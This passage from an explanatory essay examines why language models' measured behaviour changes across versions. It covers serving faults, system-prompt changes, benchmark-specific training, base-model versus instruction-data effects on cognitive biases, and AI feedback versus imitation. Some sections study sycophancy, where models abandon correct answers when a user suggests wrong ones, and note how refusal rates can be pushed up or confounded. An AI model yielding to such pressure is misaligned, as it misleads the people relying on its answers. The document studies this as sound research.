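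The coding result depended even more on the scoring. Chen and colleagues submitted answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an automatic judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code, which are useful in a chat window but make the file invalid. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, the standard error of that 18-point gain is nearly 10 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the gain is only weak evidence of better coding, though it is enough to rule out a collapse in coding ability. However, the prompt had asked for code only, so the snapshot had become worse at following that instruction, which was a problem for anyone whose software depended on it.

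Formatting can also create a false improvement. In the same study, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions through a program that searched Wikipedia. Its score rose from 1.2% with the March snapshot to 37.8% with a later one. In one example, the March snapshot had found the right answer but written it in a form the program couldn't read.

None of this shows which training stage caused the change. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed it to fine-tuning because pretraining is too expensive to repeat, and suggested that one snapshot might have been trained on more questions about primes and the other on more about composites. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish the training data that could confirm it.

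### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problem entirely to infrastructure faults. These faults overlapped in time and affected different models, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users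 got many bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Growing complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, but its engineers didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days from 25 August, and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the fault affected. The company identified the fault, reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

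The third fault was in how the software chose the next token. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) sometimes made this method return completely wrong ones. Since December 2024, a workaround for another problem had hidden the bug without Anthropic knowing. In late August Anthropic fixed that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. It first saw the effects in Haiku 3.5, then recognised them in users' complaints about Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic again doesn't say what share of requests was affected. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers isolated it with a short piece of code that gave wrong results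 on the TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors.

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate on a task from 80% to 60% (invented figures). If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that at two standard errors takes about 500,000 prompts from before the fault began and another 500,000 from after. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points, and detecting that takes about 1,250 prompts on each side.

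Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own cloud platforms, where the second and third faults never occurred and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anyone who suspected that Anthropic had retrained the model could have sent the same prompts to one of these platforms. Good answers there and bad ones from Anthropic's own servers would have suggested a serving fault rather than retraining.

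### A prompt change released with a new model

Complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect developers who used the models through the API (the interface through which programs send requests), and InfoQ's *Anthropic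 Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights did not change.

The third change, a length limit in the system prompt, could easily have been blamed on training because Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Users who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 got new weights and a new instruction together. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The new model's training can't explain that drop, because the older model got worse too.

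A system prompt can also hide a trait that training did produce, as when OpenAI told its programming tool Codex not to mention goblins.

### Practice for the test

Serving and prompts can make an unchanged model look different. With benchmarks, training often did raise the score, but people misread what kind of improvement it was. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of how a benchmark works. This differs from cheating because the model need not see any test questions. For example, Qwen 1.5's developers put question-and-answer data into pretraining, and Llama 3's developers chose their pretraining mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

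To compare old and new models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first adjusted for the amount of computation used in pretraining. They fitted the accuracy A of each model with

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where C is the computation, c the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r the score from guessing and ε noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model at equal computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19.1 points on GSM8K. This looks like a large advance in how to pretrain a model.

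To correct for this, they gave every model the same practice and compared them again. For MMLU, they took about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, about 600,000 in all. They fine-tuned each of the 56 models on these for three passes, tested it again and fitted the same equation to the new scores. The older models gained far more from the practice, and the newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant.

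The result doesn't seem to come from heavy fine-tuning making all models alike. That should also have removed the benefit of more pretraining, but models with more pretraining still did better after the practice, and the equation fitted the scores better than before. A poor choice of learning rate for the newer models didn't explain the result either, because the difference remained 0.5 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each of them its best learning rate on MMLU.

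They also produced the effect on purpose, using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the task data for one pass and compared the copies with the originals. Then they applied the full remedy to both groups. The table gives the copies' advantage over the originals in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
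| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The second row is the stronger causal evidence because the two groups differed only in the added training. It shows that practice alone can create an advantage of this size and that the remedy can remove it. It doesn't prove that practice was the only difference between the real newer and older models, whose training data is mostly secret.

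The newer models' advantage also depended on the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, usually don't list the options, and the model's answer is the one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, an advantage of 11 to 12 points appeared on the same questions. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format made the advantage disappear. Memorised test questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the newer models seem mainly to have been better at multiple choice.

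*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested the effect of pretraining data directly, by training models on documents chosen for their similarity to a set of benchmarks. These models reached the scores of a strong baseline with 55% of the computation. Choosing documents for a single benchmark often lowered the scores on others.

Giving models equal practice before a test also changes how they rank. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training questions. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order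 88% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 76%. Someone who wants to use a model as released still needs the score without extra practice.

Fine-tuning both models on the same examples works better as a remedy when comparing skills than when comparing conduct. If a researcher wanted to explain why one model flatters more than another, fine-tuning both on the same examples of honest feedback would tend to remove that difference. For traits like this, it is safer to leave the models unchanged and vary the form of the test, as with the listed options.

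### What to check first

A sensible first step is to check whether the weights changed, because if they didn't, no training stage can be responsible. Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind an API, but some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens they produce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses these to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause, though. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation and RL among the possible changes, but also rounded weights and new system prompts.

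The next check is to give both models the same prompt, including the system prompt. If a product adds its own instructions, the researcher can call both models through the API, or run the old model with the new instructions and the new model with the old ones.

Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, can also change a model's output, but fixing them doesn't make the output fully repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Even when the model always took the most probable token, its accuracy varied with the combination, and more so on harder coding problems. Rounding error caused this variation, which more precise arithmetic greatly reduced.

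A refusal test needs harmless questions that sound dangerous as well as questions the model should refuse. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly, and the share it answered fell from 21% to 5% between March and June. They took this as a sign of a stronger safety layer, but a model that had started refusing everything would show the same fall, and a tester could rule that out only by including the harmless questions.

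Repeating a test on the same model shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, and 27% of the answers differed between versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so most of the difference between versions was a real change.

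## Swapping instruction data between two base models

Two fine-tuned models usually differ in both their base model and their instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of these differences in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by also training each base model on the other's instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. They used it to look for the origin of cognitive biases in language models.

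Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates mean the same thing. Language models make similar errors. They could have learned them from pretraining text or instruction data, and some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

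An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), had pointed to instruction tuning. It measured the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble worth more on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.00, text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.29. But none of these comparisons involved training a different base model on the same instruction data.

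### Scoring a bias

Each test of a bias has a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt that adds something irrelevant. To test for anchoring, the control asks what percentage of a budget to allocate to a project, and the treatment first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If a₁ is the answer to the control and a₂ the answer to the treatment, the score is

k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

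where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the human bias. A model that raises its answer from 50% to 70% after seeing the anchor scores 20/70, or about 0.29. Itzhak and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases.

They added the certainty effect and a form of belief bias, which is how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable than when it concerns made-up objects. The score for these two is the difference in how often the model picks the target answer.

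### Three runs of everything

The two base models were OLMo-7B (an ancestor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had used the instruction dataset Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, while T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format. The resulting models had opposite belief biases, −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5, although both base models scored close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues trained all four combinations of base model and dataset with three random seeds each, making 12 models.

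Some biases varied greatly with the seed. In the three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2, the score for status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, while accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, was 45% or 46% in every run. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.10 for this combination, roughly as large as the average bias score. The limited number of tests explains little of this variation, adding a standard error of at most 0.045 by Itzhak and colleagues' calculation. They describe the variation as only slightly greater than that of MMLU, based on scores for 17 MMLU subcategories, which vary more than the overall score.

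Averaging over seeds partly reproduced the pattern of bias scores in the developers' own fine-tuned models. Across the biases, the averages correlated with the original scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which corresponds to about 24% and 35% shared variance. A perfect match was not possible because each original model is a single run and Itzhak and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning.

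### Which models resemble each other

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, a point in a space with 32 dimensions. If instruction data determines the pattern, models tuned on the same data should lie close together. If the base model determines it, models with the same base should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

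(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Itzhak and colleagues also calculated it from a finer vector with about 6,000 entries, which kept the 200 scenarios for each of the 30 biases separate.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
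| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Groups found by an algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by instruction data on both measures. When the algorithm sorted the models into two groups on the finer measure, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions. But even 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than models with different data. On the finer measure, grouping by instruction data also did significantly better than grouping by shuffled labels.

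The published scores of the 12 models allow a more direct calculation. If total variation is the sum of the models' squared distances from the average vector, the base model accounts for about 20% of it, the instruction data for 13%, the interaction between them for 11% and the seeds for 56%. Averages over so few runs are noisy, so part of the first three shares is also due to chance. After subtracting the expected chance variation, the base model's share is about twice that of the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues are right that the base matters more, but their description of instruction tuning as "making only minor adjustments" understates its effect.

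Individual biases behaved quite differently, as these averages over three seeds show.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect and belief bias varied with the base model. Belief bias was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) varied with the instruction data. Compared with Flan, Tulu-2 strengthened the halo effect (letting one good trait affect the whole judgement) in OLMo and weakened it in T5. Among 32 biases, a few clear patterns will appear by chance, so the last two rows need more seeds before anyone relies on them.

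### What the base model brings with it

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, and any of these could have produced the grouping, which Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining in their title. The fine-tuning settings also differed, because they kept the settings each base model's developers had used. OLMo's training examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long, whereas T5's answers were limited to 128. T5 presumably learned from only the beginnings of Tulu-2's longer answers, which would have made the choice of dataset matter less for T5.

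The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual. Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to each weight matrix, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They checked that this lighter tuning reproduced at least 85% of the original gain on MMLU, but it reproduced much less of some biases. T5 tuned on Flan this way had a belief bias of 0.10, compared with 0.50 in the original Flan-tuned model, and an in-group bias of 0.19, compared with 0.90. Heavier tuning might have given the instruction data a larger share of the influence on the biases.

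A replication without adapters partly answers this objection. Itzhak and colleagues tested six fully fine-tuned models released by other teams, three built on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. On the finer measure, the silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the best grouping would match the base models by chance one time in ten. One team had also trained all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so its training recipe could have made the Mistral models alike.

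To isolate the effect of pretraining data, a researcher would need two models with the same architecture, pretrained on different text and then tuned identically. Even one such pair might not be enough, because the random seed used in pretraining may also affect the result. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on the same artificial data about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task and tested it on combinations of cities from regions that had not appeared together during fine-tuning. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. If large models behave similarly, a researcher would need several pretraining runs on each body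 of text, and Itzhak and colleagues already considered one run on each too expensive.

### How tuning can strengthen a bias that came from the base

The 2023 finding that instruction tuning strengthens biases came from comparing models before and after tuning. Cross-tuning compares only tuned models with each other, so it can't measure the effect of tuning itself. Both results can therefore be true, as they are for belief bias. OLMo's belief bias went from 0.04 to about −0.2, and T5's from −0.03 to about 0.1, whichever dataset was used for tuning. The bias appeared only after tuning, but its direction depended on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and tuning brings out.

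In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a possible mechanism for a related error, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. In three of the five models they tested, eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) caused most of these switches. Copying those heads' weights from the base model into the tuned one barely changed its behaviour, so the error did not come from changes that tuning made to those heads. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing misleading suggestions. In chat format, the resulting model gave in to suggestions at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples.

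Part of the apparent increase after tuning may come from the test format. In chat format, tuning seemed to make four of Gupta and colleagues' six models give in more often. In plain text, which base models handle better, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models answered few questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a larger role for tuning. In its experiments, base models almost never followed such cues, and tuning amplified the corresponding internal signal three- to fivefold.

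*Instructed to Bias* has a similar weakness. It scored base models by which listed answer they assigned the highest probability and tuned models by the text they wrote, so some of the difference between them could come from the scoring. Testing both kinds of model with both methods would show how much.

### Opinions and writing style

Similar swaps for other behaviours have given the opposite result. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on each of two datasets, changing all the weights, and asked them 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration. The datasets were WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's models, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

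On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. This matches the data, since 72% of a sample of relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The same contrast appeared across the other models and topics. Subsequent preference optimisation on two standard datasets changed the models' stances very little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers seldom differed in stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did differ, DPO on those pairs changed the stances considerably.

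Writing style follows the instruction data even more closely. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of two models had written a text, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only 59.8% of the time when both base models had been fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues. When one copy of a Qwen base model was trained on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

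One likely reason for the difference is that instruction data contains direct examples of style and opinion. A framing effect appears only when someone compares answers to two versions of a question, and few datasets would teach it consistently. Wording also matters within a single kind of behaviour. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. Favourite answers that stayed the same when the scenario changed were nearly as common in the base model (9.8% of prompts) as after RL (12.6%), while favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

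The choice of models and datasets could also explain the contrast, since a factor accounts for more of the variation when its two versions differ more. T5 and OLMo are very different bases, while Llama 3 and Qwen3 are probably more alike. Itzhak and colleagues have released their models, so another researcher could test them with Bhatia and colleagues' questions. If the answers depended more on the instruction data even in those models, the kind of behaviour would be the better explanation. If they depended more on the base model, the choice of bases would explain more of the contrast.

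## AI feedback compared with imitation of a stronger teacher

In 2023 many developers of open chat models fine-tuned a base model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then applied preference optimisation with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging which of two answers was better. Such judgements are usually called AI feedback when a model makes them instead of people. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, 2024) describes a dataset with more than a million of them, covering 250,000 conversations. Scores rose after the second step, and people credited the feedback. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AI feedback made the answers of UC Berkeley's Starling-7B model more helpful and safer.

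The second step introduced a new training method and a stronger model at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two by having GPT-4 write the SFT answers as well.

### Two uses for the same prompts

Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts with GPT-3.5 answers and collected new answers from GPT-4 and Claude. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families in two ways. In the imitation runs, they used SFT on one teacher's answers to all the prompts. In the feedback runs, they used SFT on only 10% of those answers. For the other 90% of the prompts, a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) chose between two answers, and they trained the model on these choices with DPO.

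Using only a tenth of the prompts for SFT was not much of a handicap, because Llama 7B improved very little when it had all of them. Raghavendra summarised more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs and similarly found that a little SFT teaches a model to reason in several steps and that more brings only marginal gains.

The score was the win rate on AlpacaEval, the percentage of 805 instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to text-davinci-003's. The judge was always the same model as the critic.

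After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback could raise the win rate by over 10 points. Mistral 7B gained 14.4 points from GPT-4's feedback and reached 71.1%, but Llama 7B gained much less and reached only 45.0%. For every base model, SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well as or better than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by GPT-4's feedback. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing to SFT alone, and the same was true when Claude filled both roles.

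The effect of the feedback stage depends on the teacher. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from feedback are "virtually entirely due" to using a weaker teacher than critic. The feedback stage still helped the earlier models, since a developer who had only GPT-3.5's answers could gain 10 points or more by adding it. The mistake was to assume that GPT-4's judgements could teach a model something that GPT-4's answers couldn't. How far this applies to a particular released model, such as Starling-7B, would depend on its SFT data.

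### What the preference pairs contained

Each pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training. Developers more often draw both from the model in training, but Sharma and colleagues found that including the teacher's answer produced better models. Including it also made the feedback stage a form of distillation whenever the critic preferred the teacher's answer.

When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it compared its own answers with those of a much weaker model, and presumably it usually chose its own. These runs therefore compared two ways of imitating GPT-4 more than they compared imitation with learning from GPT-4's judgement.

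The runs with GPT-3.5 as teacher are better evidence that judgements matter, because GPT-4 wrote none of the training text. Even in those runs, some of the gain could have come from preferring GPT-3.5's answers to the weaker model's, which doesn't require a critic. A run in which the teacher's answer was always labelled as preferred would measure this part of the gain. Another run in which both answers came from the model being trained would measure how much the critic helps when there is no teacher to imitate.

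Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions ranked by reward to explain why imitation did so well. The teacher's actions centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's actions gave a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 comparisons between the student's own actions. Feedback improved the student, but the comparisons contained almost no excellent actions to reinforce. This explains why feedback on a weak model's own answers has limits, but not why feedback produced no gain when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, because each pair then did contain an excellent answer.

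Sharma and colleagues also investigated why feedback improved Llama 7B so little. The model's own answers might have made poor training pairs, so the researchers swapped the pairs between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the win rates after feedback.

| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

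Mistral 7B finished 23.5 points ahead of Llama 7B with either set of pairs. Using Mistral 7B's pairs instead of Llama 7B's raised either model's win rate by 2.6 points, but each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that difference could be noise. Poor pairs therefore weren't the main reason for Llama 7B's low score. However, if the GPT-3.5 answer in each pair stayed the same, the swap changed only part of each pair. The final scores also reflect how good each model was before feedback, so the 23.5-point gap doesn't measure how well each one learned from it.

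### How far the result extends

Using the critic as the judge should have favoured the feedback runs, because they were trained on the critic's preferences. Imitation still did as well or better, which makes the result stronger. But GPT-4 may also score answers higher when they resemble its own, and that would help the models that imitated it. Having Claude judge the models trained with GPT-4, and vice versa, would show how large this advantage was.

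Length is another possible explanation. At the time, the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* suggested that longer answers accounted for many good results on AlpacaEval. If GPT-4 wrote longer answers than GPT-3.5 and also preferred longer ones, a model could have learned to write at length from either GPT-4's answers or its judgements. The combined limit of 512 tokens for prompt and answer during training restricted this effect but did not rule it out.

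There is little evidence on RL itself, because the main experiments used DPO. In the later conference version, Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO on Mistral 7B, with GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic. The best of five settings gained 3.4 points, which could be noise. They suspect their limited computing budget is why PPO did so much worse than DPO.

They also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and those who write thousands of demonstrations may put little effort into each. People's preferences can therefore be better training data than their demonstrations. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one because the model has to read both.

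AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, not how safely it behaves. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to train safe behaviour, but they didn't test whether imitating a careful teacher would work as well.

### Learning from the difference between weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference pairs of poor answers can make a good model better. If preference pairs mainly passed on the quality of the preferred answers, these pairs should make it worse. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on what was left, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs.

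In a second experiment, the preferred answers came from Llama 3.1 8B itself and the rejected ones from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so the model had no answers better than its own to learn from. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weak models' preferred answers | 56.1 |
| DPO, weak models' answers over still weaker ones | 64.5 |
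| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

Seed variation could explain DPO's gains of 0.6 and 0.4 points. The contrast with SFT is much clearer, at 8.4 points on the weak models' answers.

Larger gains came from a test on Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT checkpoint but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the original data had raised it to 63.0, although GPT-4o rated the preferred answers in that data higher,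 at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. Its choices matched the rule of preferring the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. In this case, a strong critic's judgements worked no better overall than that rule. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain from feedback in the 2024 experiment came from how the pairs were built.

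### Why a weaker teacher can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and labels an input by which side of a dividing plane it falls on. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the correct one. The model's accuracy is then

1 − arccos(α)/π.

The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. On average, each update moves it along

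θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and worse teachers, scaled to length 1. The part of this that points in the correct direction is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if the student is better than both.

The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. This part harms the student when those errors line up with the student's own, which is rare when there are many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the teachers' cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so each update has a component of 0.28 in the correct direction. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve the student, provided that training stops before the errors accumulate.

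With language models, making the preferred answer better than the rejected one doesn't always improve the student. Geng and colleagues took the two answers from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's scores rose as the quality gap between the answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. In these two runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the student to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

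Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with the version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning first. They tried to improve on OLMo 2's preference data by using better models to write the answers, but the resulting model was no better. They suggest this was probably because all the answers were now too good to provide a useful contrast. They then built GPT-judged pairs with a deliberate contrast and combined them with pairs based on model size. The two kinds improved different benchmarks, and the combination worked better overall.

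### Preference data as hidden distillation

In pairs like these, other models write both answers, so the student can acquire traits from models that its developer never thought of as teachers. It also learns something different from what SFT would teach it. Geng and colleagues show this by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9.

| Training | Headings per answer |
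|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings. DPO on the same preferred answers pushed it far beyond three, until it turned almost every word into a heading. DPO thus amplified the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and when both had three headings, it left the model's own habit almost unchanged.

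Conduct could change in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 20% of borderline requests, the model that writes the preferred answers refuses 10%, and the one that writes the rejected answers refuses 5% (all invented figures). SFT on the preferred answers should lower the student's refusal rate, while DPO on the pairs could raise it. To trace a trait back through preference data, an investigator therefore needs to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones, because the preferred answers alone could suggest a change in the wrong direction.

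Differences in answer length often get into preference data unnoticed. In much of Olmo 3's preference data, the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues controlled for length during DPO, which made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance.

### Changing only the training objective

Comparing SFT with DPO on the same preferred answers nearly isolates the effect of the objective, except that DPO also uses the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues' reversed and equal pairs help isolate the effect of the contrast between the answers in each pair, because they change only that contrast and keep the method the same. SFT on the model's own answers is a rough control for the effect of further training. It lowered the score by 1.2 points, compared with 7.8 for SFT on the weak models' answers, so most of the 7.8-point loss came from the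 content of those answers rather than from further training.

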